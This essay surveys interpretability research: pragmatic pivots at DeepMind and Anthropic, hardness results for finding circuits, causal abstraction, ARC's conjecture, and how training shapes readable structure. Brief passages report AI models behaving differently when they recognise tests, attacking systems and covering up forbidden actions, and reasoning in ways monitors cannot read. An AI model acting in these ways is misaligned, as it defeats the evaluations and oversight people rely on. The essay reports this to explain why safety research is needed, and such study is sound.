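Nanda opened the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not misbehave in Anthropic's standard tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted this direction, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Autoencoder features did no better than this direction.

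Some readers thought DeepMind had made a mistake. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that researchers can rarely predict how the most important discoveries will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work by its effects within ten years. The team agreed that part of the field should continue curiosity-driven research, but thought too many people were already doing it.

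### Anthropic follows

Anthropic had invested more than anyone else in complete reverse-engineering. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team had shifted its focus substantially over the past year. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on studying models at several levels of abstraction.

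Lindsey attributes the change largely to growing demand. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and explaining why often requires finding out what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Models have also become better at solving tasks without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also wants to understand how training shapes a model's behaviour in new situations.

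### Out of reach, or put aside?

These decisions could mean that full understanding is unattainable, or only that other work was more urgent. There is good evidence of pessimism at DeepMind. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists obstacles that researchers had not overcome, including superposition spread across several layers and self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when researchers switch one off. Robert Wiblin, introducing a 2025 interview with Nanda, reported that Nanda considered the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead". The DeepMind team also wrote that it would favour research with quick feedback even if human-level AI were 20 years away, so urgency cannot be its only reason.

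But the team added that more ambitious goals might still be achievable with time and investment. It was mainly disappointed with sparse autoencoders, and one tool can fail on a network that another can read. Cammarata's essay appeared almost a year after DeepMind's decision, as did the measurements by Tigges and colleagues, who found readable functions in most of the neurons they studied.

Anthropic's change fits the second interpretation better, because Lindsey's reasons concern what people need from interpretability now. But slow progress probably made it easier to put the original goal aside. If attribution graphs had explained nine prompts out of ten, they would have been the obvious tool for investigating incidents, and the urgent work would have given Anthropic another reason to improve them. Because the graphs explained a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, the original goal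 and the urgent work were more likely to compete for the same people.

Neither decision is strong evidence that full understanding is impossible. A team that expected it to take 15 years, and expected dangerous systems within five, would have good reason to work on something else. The measured errors and the disagreements between autoencoders are better evidence about the networks than funding decisions are, although they partly reflect the tools.

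### Whether a model can fit into a human-sized account

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott had argued before either change that the goal itself was mistaken. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they point to years of methods that attracted excitement and then disappointed, which they attribute to the nature of complex systems. The behaviour of the weather or a brain depends on too many interactions for scientists to reduce it to a short list of mechanisms, and Hendrycks and Hiscott see no reason to expect large neural networks to be different. A one-terabyte model would have to shrink a millionfold to fit into a book, and most of what it does would probably be lost.

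They recommend working from the top down, studying patterns of activation across a whole network and using them to monitor and control it. Psychologists similarly study memory without tracing every neuron involved. After DeepMind's announcement, a commenter who linked to the article called the outcome "entirely foreseeable".

One reply is that an explanation does not have to cover the whole model. A doctor can explain why a patient's kidneys are failing without a complete account of the human body, and the Dallas graph explains one answer in a few steps. Hendrycks and Hiscott could answer that such graphs work for only a minority of prompts and even then leave out most of the computation. Safety researchers also want to know whether a model will ever do something dangerous, which they cannot learn from an explanation of one answer.

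The DeepMind team takes a middle position. It suspects that networks have some readable structure, which contains the main factors behind their behaviour, and a long tail of increasingly messy rules of thumb that also improve performance. Interpretability has succeeded with the readable structure and made little progress with the rest. If this is right, Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument applies only to the tail. Nobody has measured how often something important depends on the tail.

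Within days of DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), arguing that researchers were still making progress towards circuits that are both simpler and more faithful to the network. But much of this progress came from training networks to be easier to read, so it is weaker evidence about whether people can compress an ordinary model.

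Others question whether any one person needs to be able to understand the whole account. People use encyclopedias and large programs that no one person has read in full, and AI agents can already search through a network's parts and test explanations of them. A library of millions of descriptions might be useful if an agent could find the few relevant to a particular question. But people would then have to trust the agent's selection, and current agents are opaque models too.

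## Mathematical limits on explaining a trained network

AI agents can search through a network's parts faster than people can, but some searches would take too long on any computer. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, the separate units that make up its attention layers. A researcher who wants to know which heads a task depends on has 2^144 (about 2 × 10^43) possible subsets to consider. A computer testing a billion subsets a second would need about 7 × 10^26 years to test them all.

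A search can be easy even when there are many candidates. A computer can alphabetise a list of 38 names instantly because it doesn't have to try each of the roughly 5 × 10^44 possible orders. The search for circuits might have a similar shortcut.

### The cost of finding a circuit

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how hard it is to find circuits in simple feed-forward networks, which also occur inside transformers. They call a set of neurons a sufficient circuit if it still gives the whole network's output when all the other neurons are removed. They proved that finding a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-complete, even for a single input. A proposed circuit can be checked quickly, but a fast method of finding one would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.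 Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. A method counts as fast if its running time grows like a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n³, rather than exponentially, like 2^n. For n = 100, n³ is a million and 2^n is about 10^30.

Looking only for very small circuits still leaves a very large search. A layer of 4,096 neurons contains about 4 × 10^29 different sets of ten neurons, and the proofs make it unlikely that any method can avoid this kind of growth in general, even in a shallow network. Accepting a circuit close to the smallest size does not help either, because Adolfi and colleagues found the problem just as hard under every type of approximation they considered.

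Other questions about circuits vary in difficulty. In this table, "easy" means that a fast method exists, and "hard" means that one almost certainly does not:

| What the researcher wants to find | For given inputs | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A small set of neurons that gives the same output alone | Hard | Harder still |
| A small set whose removal changes the output | Hard | Hard |
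| A small set that produces another input's output when it receives that input's activations | Hard | Hard |
| A set of any size that gives the same output alone, plus one neuron it cannot do without | Easy | Unknown |
| Neurons that respond strongly to one list of inputs and weakly to another | Easy | Unknown |

The fourth task has a fast method. Suppose a network labels a picture "cat" but no longer does so once all its neurons are removed. If a researcher removes the neurons one at a time in a fixed order, the label must change at some step. The neurons left just before that step are enough to produce the label, but removing the next one changes it. The researcher can find such a step by repeatedly halving the range of steps to search, which takes about 20 runs for a million neurons. But the resulting set may still contain hundreds of thousands of neurons that contribute nothing to the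 label.

Adolfi and colleagues think that current methods mostly find circuits of this kind. One well-known method removes a component whenever this barely changes the output. Suppose neuron A could do a job alone, and neurons B and C could do it together. If the method removes A first, it ends with B and C and never finds the smaller circuit. The proofs may also help explain why a circuit that matches a model on the researchers' own data often fails on other data, since matching the model on every input is a harder problem.

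The proofs cover networks with any weights, including weights chosen by hand, so none of these results depend on gradient descent. *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023) proves a similar result about finding circuits in cognitive systems. Ordinary logic circuits raise the same difficulty, because deciding whether one ever outputs 1 is also NP-complete. Legg's theorem was about how long a predictor has to be, but these results show that even a short explanation can be hard to find.

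### Hard cases and typical cases

A problem is NP-hard because of its worst cases, and most of the cases people care about may be much easier. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of choosing which variables to make true so that a logical formula is true. It is NP-complete, yet programs that solve it work reasonably well in practice. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers could translate the search for a small sufficient circuit on a given input into a satisfiability problem and use those programs. Researchers cannot do this efficiently for circuits that must work on every input.

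Trained networks might also be easier to explain than the worst case. If a network contains many circuits that do the same job, a crude search is more likely to find one. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods often disagree with one another and find circuits that do not match the model. Those failures could also come from immature methods, so they are weak evidence about the networks. Adolfi and colleagues also write that their results "should not paralyze efforts" to interpret models.

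Researchers also rarely need the smallest circuit. The Dallas graph was useful although nobody had shown that it contained the fewest possible features, and an explanation that uses 60 neurons where 50 would do still explains the behavior. The proofs are a bigger obstacle to safety guarantees, because a developer who wants to be sure that no small group of neurons can ever trigger a dangerous output has to rule out every such group on every input.

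### More than one explanation

Even with unlimited time to search, researchers might find several explanations and have no way to choose between them. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same model yield different features, but the autoencoders themselves could be the cause. Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) avoided this doubt by studying networks so small that they could enumerate the candidate explanations. They found that many algorithms can fit the same network, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) note in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*.

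A network with two neurons is enough to show how this happens. It has to answer 1 if exactly one of its inputs, A and B, is on, and 0 otherwise:

neuron 1 = ReLU(A + B)

neuron 2 = ReLU(A + B − 1)

output = neuron 1 − 2 × neuron 2

| Inputs that are on | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In a logical explanation of this network, neuron 1 detects that at least one input is on, neuron 2 detects that both are, and the answer is yes if the first condition holds and the second does not. In an arithmetic explanation, neuron 1 adds up the inputs, neuron 2 measures how far the total exceeds 1, and the output is the total minus twice the excess. If any output above 0.5 counts as a yes, both explanations also correctly predict what happens when a researcher replaces one neuron's activation with its value from a different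 input.

New inputs can distinguish the two explanations. If A has a strength of 2 and B is off, the logical explanation predicts a yes, because only one input is on. The arithmetical explanation predicts 2 − 2 × 1 = 0, which is what the network outputs. Very small tasks may therefore exaggerate the problem, since they have few inputs that could rule out a rival explanation. A language model has far more inputs and parts, and the additional parts allow more rival explanations.

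The same ambiguity exists in ordinary software. Someone who has only the compiled program may be unable to tell whether its programmer thought of a step as doubling a number or as adding it to itself. The programmer's intention would answer the question, but a trained network has no programmer who intended either. In this respect, the training method makes explanation harder, although a researcher who can predict what a network will do may not care which of two equivalent descriptions is correct.

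### When any algorithm fits any network

A standard way to test an explanation of a network is to replace some of its activations on one input with those from another. If each step of a simple algorithm corresponds to a part of the network, and swaps in the network have the same effects as the corresponding swaps in the algorithm, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Researchers first describe the activations in new coordinates using a reversible function called the alignment map, because a step may correspond to a pattern across many neurons. The usual linear maps only rotate or reflect the axes, while non-linear maps can also bend and stretch the space.

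Sutter and colleagues proved that without limits on the map, this test rules out almost nothing. Any algorithm that solves a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, as long as:

- the possible inputs form a list, even an endless one, as texts do
- no layer loses information about the input
- every layer has activations that would lead to each possible output
- the network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into it

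The proof works because the map can act as a lookup table. Each input produces a different pattern of activations, so the map can identify the input from its pattern and return the values the algorithm would have at that point. When a researcher changes one of these values, the map can compute the output the algorithm would then give and return activations that lead to it.

Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find such maps in practice, using small language models and sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana". Their algorithm had one intermediate step, which recorded whether the giver was the first or the second person named. In a model with 410 million parameters, a non-linear map made the algorithm fit almost perfectly at every stage of the model's training, even at the start, when the weights were random, though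 the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps.

Restricting the map makes the test meaningful again. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model, and their fit followed the model's performance more closely. But there is strong evidence that networks represent some concepts non-linearly, and researchers who allow only linear maps could miss those concepts. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

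Researchers can also require a map to work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on names that were not in the maps' training data, the fit was poor. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that success on new cases separates a good explanation from a trivial one. It compares the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, a physical system can count as carrying out almost any computation. The paper accepts that a network does carry out the algorithm in this minimal sense, but adds that people usually want an explanation to predict new behaviour. For example, a child might be able to judge whether two shapes match and whether two faces have the same expression. If the child is using a general idea of sameness, the child should also be able to match arrows that point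 up or down, whereas a lookup table for shapes and faces gives no prediction about arrows.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends two other safeguards, giving each step of the algorithm a separate part of the network and changing several steps at once, but concedes that a contrived map can still pass if it is complex enough.

The theorem and the circuit proofs are not specific to gradient-trained networks, and Putnam and Searle's arguments apply to a chip running a hand-written program as much as to a brain. However, the experiments suggest that training gave the 410-million-parameter model a structure that the random network lacked. As the model learned, simpler and simpler maps were enough for a perfect fit.

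### The hope that surprising behaviour has a reason

People can use cryptography to plant behaviours in a network that no efficient inspection can find. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) list such concealment among the reasons models have resisted theoretical analysis. But nobody deliberately hides most of what a network learns. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to explain networks mathematically, hopes that all surprising behaviour in a network has an explanation.

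The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that when an outrageous coincidence seems to occur in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find out why. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a precise conjecture about reversible logic circuits, which transform strings of 0s and 1s without giving two inputs the same output.

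The strings are 3n digits long, and the coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs (2^20) end in ten zeros. In a random circuit, each has roughly a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them should. The chance that none does is roughly:

(1 − 1/1,024)^1,048,576 ≈ e^−1,024 ≈ 10^−445

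Some circuits have this property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every digit turns ten zeros into ten ones. According to the conjecture, there is a fast program that checks a circuit using a short hint, which corresponds to Gowers's reason. The program would accept every circuit with the property when given a suitable hint, but would reject 99% of random circuits whatever the hint.

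The conjecture allows the program to be wrong about a few circuits, so a hint only has to provide good evidence, not a proof. If the program had to be right about every circuit, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists doubt. That equality would mean that short proofs exist for a huge class of statements that seem to lack them.

ARC cares about such circuits because a trained network also does something very unlikely, predicting its training data far better than a random network would. If the conjecture turned out to be false, ARC might lose faith that networks are explainable and change its research direction. Dunbar and Aaronson take a step towards a version of the conjecture for neural networks. They show that very wide random networks give nearly independent outputs for different inputs if the function in each neuron averages zero over normally distributed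 inputs. ReLU meets this condition only if one subtracts about 0.4 from it. They propose using networks that meet the condition in place of the logic circuits. In their view, a true conjecture would be evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure. If it is false, they would take that as evidence that inscrutable circuits are common and probably occur in AI models.

Both versions compare special cases with random circuits or networks, so neither is directly about what gradient descent produces. The conjecture is also only that a hint exists, and finding it could be as hard as finding the smallest circuit. The Alignment Research Center's later *Competing with sampling* addresses this second gap. It suggests building the explanation during training, with an algorithm that processes each update and takes no longer than the training itself. The training method would then be part of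 the solution, because the history of the weights could reveal structure that is hard to find in the finished network.

ARC aims to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. Finding a single case by testing the model on random inputs would take about 10^18 runs. Someone who knew that the events were independent could estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply them. So far ARC has worked on much simpler systems than language models, such as random networks and trained networks with two layers. Its executive director calls the programme "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

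ARC does not expect people to understand these explanations, which could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. An algorithm would process them instead. If the programme succeeded, developers might know that a model would cause a catastrophe once in 10^18 uses but still be unable to say why it gave any particular answer.

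## Whether gradient descent builds messier structure than other searches

The proofs about finding circuits apply to any network, whatever method produced its weights. To find out whether gradient descent makes networks harder to read, researchers need to compare two networks that do the same job but come from different searches. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison with networks that each draw a single picture.

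### Two networks that draw the same skull

Each network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running it on every pixel produces a picture that shows everything the network can do. Researchers can display a neuron the same way, by colouring each pixel according to the neuron's activation there. They can't show a language model's behaviour this completely, because it has far too many possible inputs.

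One set of networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures from 2008 until about 2016. A visitor saw 15 pictures and picked one or more as parents. An algorithm called NEAT then made 15 more by randomly changing the weights in the parents' networks and occasionally adding a neuron or a connection. Visitors could publish a picture they liked, and others could breed from it. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) used the surviving record, which contains 9,758 published pictures and their ancestry.

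Kumar and colleagues took three evolved networks, which draw a skull, a butterfly and an apple, and rewrote each in ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then used gradient descent to train networks with the same layers, starting from random weights, to reproduce the pictures. The trained networks' pictures looked just like the originals, but their neurons differed from those in the evolved networks.

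In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers. The network contains only 24 distinct neuron patterns, and separate neurons correspond to the skull's overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. In the gradient-trained copy, the neurons show irregular patches and fine ripples, and the two halves of the picture match only in the final layer.

The researchers also varied one weight at a time. In the evolved networks, one weight changed the height of the skull's mouth, another made the skull wink, and a third swung the apple's stem from side to side. In the gradient-trained skull, every weight they varied distorted the picture in ways that made no sense as changes to a skull.

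A pair of eyes is enough to show how identical pictures can respond so differently. Let x run from −1 at the left edge of the picture to 1 at the right. Let bump(z) equal 1 when z is 0 and fade to 0 by the time z reaches 0.5 or −0.5. Here are two ways to draw the eyes:

shared: brightness = w × bump(|x| − 0.5)

separate: brightness = w₁ × bump(x + 0.5) + w₂ × bump(x − 0.5)

When every weight is 1, both formulas give the same brightness at every point. Raising w to 1.2 brightens both eyes, but raising w₁ to 1.2 brightens only the left one.

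Kumar and colleagues would call the second version fractured, because it splits one idea into disconnected pieces that duplicate each other. They call a network entangled when features that should be independent affect one another. In the gradient-trained apple network, for example, changing a single weight altered both the fruit's size and its stem. They hypothesize that training a network towards a specific objective, usually by gradient descent, tends to produce a "fractured entangled representation". The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which each idea occurs once and separate ideas stay separate.

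### Whether gradient descent is to blame

The two methods differ in much more than how they update weights. Picbreeder had no target picture, its networks started small and grew, and people decided which ones survived. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between steps 20 and 36, long before anything looked like a skull, and later pictures inherited it. People also tend to like symmetry. The gradient-trained network had only the finished skull to learn from, and matching a single picture doesn't reward a network for being able to make the skull wink.

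A 2011 experiment by Woolley and Stanley separates some of these factors. They ran NEAT without people, using Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks had significantly more neurons and connections than the originals, even though the experiment did not use gradient descent. Kumar and colleagues take this as a hint that a fixed target may matter more than the choice of algorithm, and write that the problem is "almost certainly not exclusive to SGD" (stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of the method). This evidence is indirect, because a network can be larger than it needs to be without being fractured.

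If they are right, opacity would still come from a flaw in the training method, but the flaw would be scoring a network only on how close its outputs come to a target. Developers train language models to predict text in the same way. Replacing gradient descent with evolution while keeping the target would not be enough to fix the flaw.

To study the human contribution separately, Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder with AI models in place of the visitors. The AI models' pictures were less varied and evocative than people's, and changed in smaller steps. One human lineage went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car, while an AI lineage reached its car through a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament. Earle and colleagues studied how the search unfolds, so it is still unknown whether networks chosen by AI models are as tidy inside as those chosen by people.

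Three pictures are also a small sample, and people picked them from a space of mostly meaningless blobs. But they are probably not flukes. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Huizinga, Stanley and Clune, which found that Picbreeder networks commonly had separate controls for features such as an apple's size and the angle of its stem.

Another possible objection is that the gradient-trained networks are tidy, but not at the level of individual neurons, just as the features in the pentagon did not line up with single numbers. Kumar and colleagues tested this by describing each layer with new axes, chosen to capture as much of the variation as possible. The gradient-trained skull network looked slightly more organised, but still nothing like the evolved one. They also changed groups of weights in random directions, a test that does not depend on the choice of axes, and again only the evolved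 skull changed in meaningful ways. Networks made entirely of ReLU neurons were fractured too.

### Gradient descent with different wiring or a different goal

Two follow-up studies from 2026 suggest that changing the network or the objective helps, which would mean that gradient descent is not the whole problem.

In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved networks' sparse wiring, reset the other weights and trained them by gradient descent. Some neurons became symmetric, but the result was fragile. The researchers then started from a fully connected network and repeatedly removed neurons that nearly duplicated others in the same layer, retraining after each round. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining neurons had clearer, more symmetric patterns.

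To measure this, they changed each remaining weight slightly and asked an AI model whether the picture still showed, for example, a skull. The score is the share of weights that pass. Three standard ways of removing weights scored zero on all three pictures at the same final size, so sparseness alone did not raise the score. The score also peaked at a particular number of layers for each picture and fell quickly on either side. The score is a rough measure because a weight can pass by having almost no effect.

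Do and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect mess in large networks. Suppose a picture needs P reusable parts, and a network has L layers of W neurons. They argue that among all the networks that draw the picture well, the share built from those parts is at most:

W! ÷ ((W − P)! × W^(P × (L − 1)))

For three parts and three layers of 10 neurons, this is 720 ÷ 1,000,000, or about 0.07%. With 20 neurons per layer, it falls to about 0.01%. But the calculation treats training as a random draw from all the good solutions, which gradient descent is not. Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 has an almost entirely readable last layer, which is evidence that a large network can have a tidy structure.

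Fitting three pictures into one network destroyed the structure that Do and colleagues had found. This is worrying for language models, which have to learn about many subjects at once. But Kumar and colleagues suggest that related pictures could have the opposite effect. A network trained on thousands of pictures of skulls might start to represent symmetry once, because that would avoid repetition.

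Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, kept gradient descent and changed the objective. Two of them, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, had also worked on the original study. They train a small second network, which they call a unified factored organizer, to compress the first network's activations and then rebuild them. The first network has to keep the rebuilding error low as well as do its task:

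total loss = task loss + λ × rebuilding error

Training a network alongside a second network that compresses its activations favours regularity, because a regular pattern is easier to compress than a patchwork. In one version, the second network has to compress a neuron's activations on all 65,536 pixels into two numbers. It learns only from the activations it already reconstructs best, so that the first network has to produce more regular patterns instead of the second learning to handle irregular ones.

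Networks trained this way to draw the butterfly had more symmetric neurons than ordinary networks. The improvement depended on the random starting weights, and the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. Still, gradient descent produced tidier structure when the objective rewarded it, without help from people or evolution.

### Addition on a clock

Gradient descent has also found clean algorithms without any such help. The best-known case is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2.

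In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer did clock arithmetic with 113 numbers instead of 12. The network represented each number as a point on a circle and added two numbers by adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, for example, each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The angles add up to 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, the position of 2.

A network has no direct way to add angles, but it can represent each angle by its cosine and sine and combine them with rules from school trigonometry:

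cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

These are the cosine and sine of 60°. The network then scores every possible answer c by cos(a + b − c), which is largest when c is correct. On one circle, the neighbouring answers 1 and 3 score almost as well as 2. The network therefore uses several circles on which the numbers are in different orders. If each hour moves 150° around a second circle, the scores are:

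| Answer | First circle | Second circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The correct answer now scores 1 higher than the next-best answer, instead of 0.13 higher. With 113 numbers, the difference on a single circle would be only about 0.0015.

Later in 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues named this method the Clock and showed that some networks use another, which they named the Pizza. In the Pizza method, the network averages the two points instead of multiplying cosines and sines. The point for 9 is (0, −1) and the point for 5 is (−0.87, 0.5), so their midpoint is (−0.43, −0.25), at an angle of 210°. Doubling that angle gives 420°, or 60° again. The method fails for opposite numbers such as 3 and 9, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle and has no direction, so the network has to rely on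 other circles for those pairs.

Small changes in a network's design or starting weights determined which method it learned, and some networks used several at once. So gradient descent can find a compact algorithm, but researchers who understand one trained network cannot assume that the next works the same way.

These networks also went through an untidy stage first, in which they memorised the training examples. Only much later did they become accurate on new ones, a pattern researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the circles formed gradually, well before accuracy on new examples jumped. Sheppard and colleagues saw the same gradual change in a network that learned division with 97 numbers. It trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems and got those right within 1,000 steps, but took about 79,000 steps to solve the rest.

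They used this task to test whether regular structure helps a network learn. The table gives the median number of steps a network took to solve at least 99% of the new problems. Weight decay is a common rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which favours simpler solutions.

| Training | With weight decay | Without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98,000 | 1,255,000 |
| With the best second network | 8,000 | 11,000 |

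Without weight decay, two of the eight networks trained with this second network never solved the task. The counts also leave out the extra computing each step requires. But the ordinary networks all solved the task eventually, even without weight decay, so their early patchwork was not permanent.

Generalizing from modular arithmetic, the philosopher David Freeborn argues in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* (2026) that networks usually find a patchwork first and are under little pressure to unify it once their predictions are good enough. Unification typically requires a strong preference for simple solutions and a subject with regularities to discover. Modular addition meets both conditions unusually well, whereas isolated facts, such as the capitals of countries, offer few regularities.

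### Signs of patchwork in larger models

The evidence from large models is mixed, and some of it comes from their behaviour. When GPT-3, from 2020, was asked to count three pencils, two pens and four erasers, it correctly answered nine in all three tries. When the objects were three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered ten every time. Kumar and colleagues infer that it used different mechanisms for the two sums. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but the mechanisms may have merged or each may have improved separately.

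Sheppard and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-5 (2025) followed instructions 18.3% less well when they were reworded without a change in meaning. This too is weak evidence of fracture, because a model with a single mechanism for a task could fail in the same way if it parsed the reworded request incorrectly.

Studies of models' internals give more direct evidence. Researchers trained a transformer on moves from the board game Othello, and it learned to keep track of the board. It seemed to do so with many narrow rules, such as one that applies only when a player has just moved to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied. Language models often do arithmetic with a similar collection of rules of thumb. When Claude added 36 and 59, for example, one part of the computation only estimated the total from the rough sizes of the two numbers.

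But researchers have also found regular curves in language models' activations for days of the week, colours and counting. A circle suits days of the week, as it does modular addition, because both wrap around.

Sheppard and colleagues suggest that the more training data covers a topic, the more tidily a model may represent it. Researchers could test this by comparing how one model does the same kind of calculation in common and rare settings. If they are right, more data would make some parts of a model easier to read, but the parts that deal with rare situations, where people most want to predict a model's behaviour, would improve last.

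### Tuning language models without gradients

Picbreeder's method would not work on a language model, because nobody could judge enough random changes to billions of weights. But researchers can now adjust large models without backpropagation. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) did this for all the weights of models with billions of parameters. They were fine-tuning, or further training models that had already learned from text.

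An evolution strategy makes many copies of a model, adds random noise to each copy's weights, and scores the copies on a task. It then moves the original towards the noise that scored well. The update that *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) gives is:

new weights = old weights + α × average of (normalised score × noise)

Here α is the step size. Take the earlier model that multiplies its input by a weight w of 0.5, with an input of 2 and a target of 3. Raising w to 0.6 in one copy gives an error of 3.24, and lowering it to 0.4 in another gives 4.84. After normalising, their scores are 1 and −1. The noise, in units of 0.1, was also 1 and −1, so the average of score times noise is 1. With α at 0.1, w rises to 0.6. Gradient descent would also have raised w, because it follows the slope of the error, and the copies' scores show which way the error slopes.

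An evolution strategy is therefore much closer to gradient descent than to Picbreeder. It has a fixed objective, a fixed network and no people choosing among the results. Unlike gradient descent, though, it scores a model by how well its noisy copies perform. In 2018 Lehman and colleagues found that this favours weights that still work when slightly changed, a property that the Picbreeder skull had and its gradient-trained copy lacked.

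Comparisons of language models have so far looked at their answers. Qiu and colleagues found that evolution strategies could compete with reinforcement learning, the usual method of fine-tuning by reward, and *Beyond the Best Guess* compares how often at least one of several attempts at a mathematics problem succeeds. Neither result shows whether the models' internal structure became tidier. Even examining that structure might reveal little difference, because gradient descent had already built most of it before fine-tuning began. A fair test would require training two language models from scratch, one with gradient descent and one with evolution strategies, until they predicted text equally well.

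### Theories of how circuits form

A theory of which circuits training produces would make such experiments easier to interpret. In Imbue's interview *learning mechanics*, the researcher Daniel Kunin describes learning as movement, because "learning is changing parameters". This research aims to explain that movement with equations, as physicists do for moving objects.

In 2014 Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved the equations for simple networks without bent functions, which learn the strongest patterns in their data first. The model with two weights multiplied together shows why. The slope for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so both change slowly while they are tiny and faster as they grow. Early in training they grow roughly exponentially, at a rate set by the strength of the pattern. A pair of weights takes about 4.6 units of time to grow from 0.01 to 1 at a rate of 1,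 and about 9.2 at a rate of 0.5. The network therefore seems to learn one pattern suddenly, then pause before learning the next.

Kunin and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of analysis to two-layer networks with nonlinear activation functions. For a simplified network that learns modular addition, they derived the order in which it picks up the circles that Nanda and colleagues had found by inspection.

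Kumar and colleagues also think the order of learning is crucial, but they have only an informal argument about language models. People learn arithmetic before calculus, but a language model is trained on both at once, so it may develop separate arithmetic for calculus problems before its general arithmetic is good enough to reuse. The solved equations cover only networks with one or two simple tasks and no earlier skills to build on, so nobody can yet use them to predict whether a language model will end up with one circuit for addition or dozens.

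## Training networks so that they are easier to read

Developers can influence which circuits a network learns without a complete theory of how circuits form. Cammarata made InceptionV1's last layer readable by changing its architecture, and Sheppard and colleagues made small picture-drawing networks tidier by changing the objective. Both still used gradient descent. If similar changes work for language models, their opacity is a design choice within gradient-based training, and the main question is what developers must give up to make a model readable.

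### Forcing most weights to zero

In an ordinary (dense) transformer, almost no weight is exactly zero, so each neuron reads from every number in the residual stream and writes to all of them. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code while removing most of these connections. After each update, the training program keeps only the largest weights in each grid, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero. If it kept half the weights in a grid containing 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −1.2, they would become 0.9, 0, 0 and −1.2. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough to be kept. The network starts out dense, and the program gradually reduces the share of weights it keeps during the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is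 nonzero.

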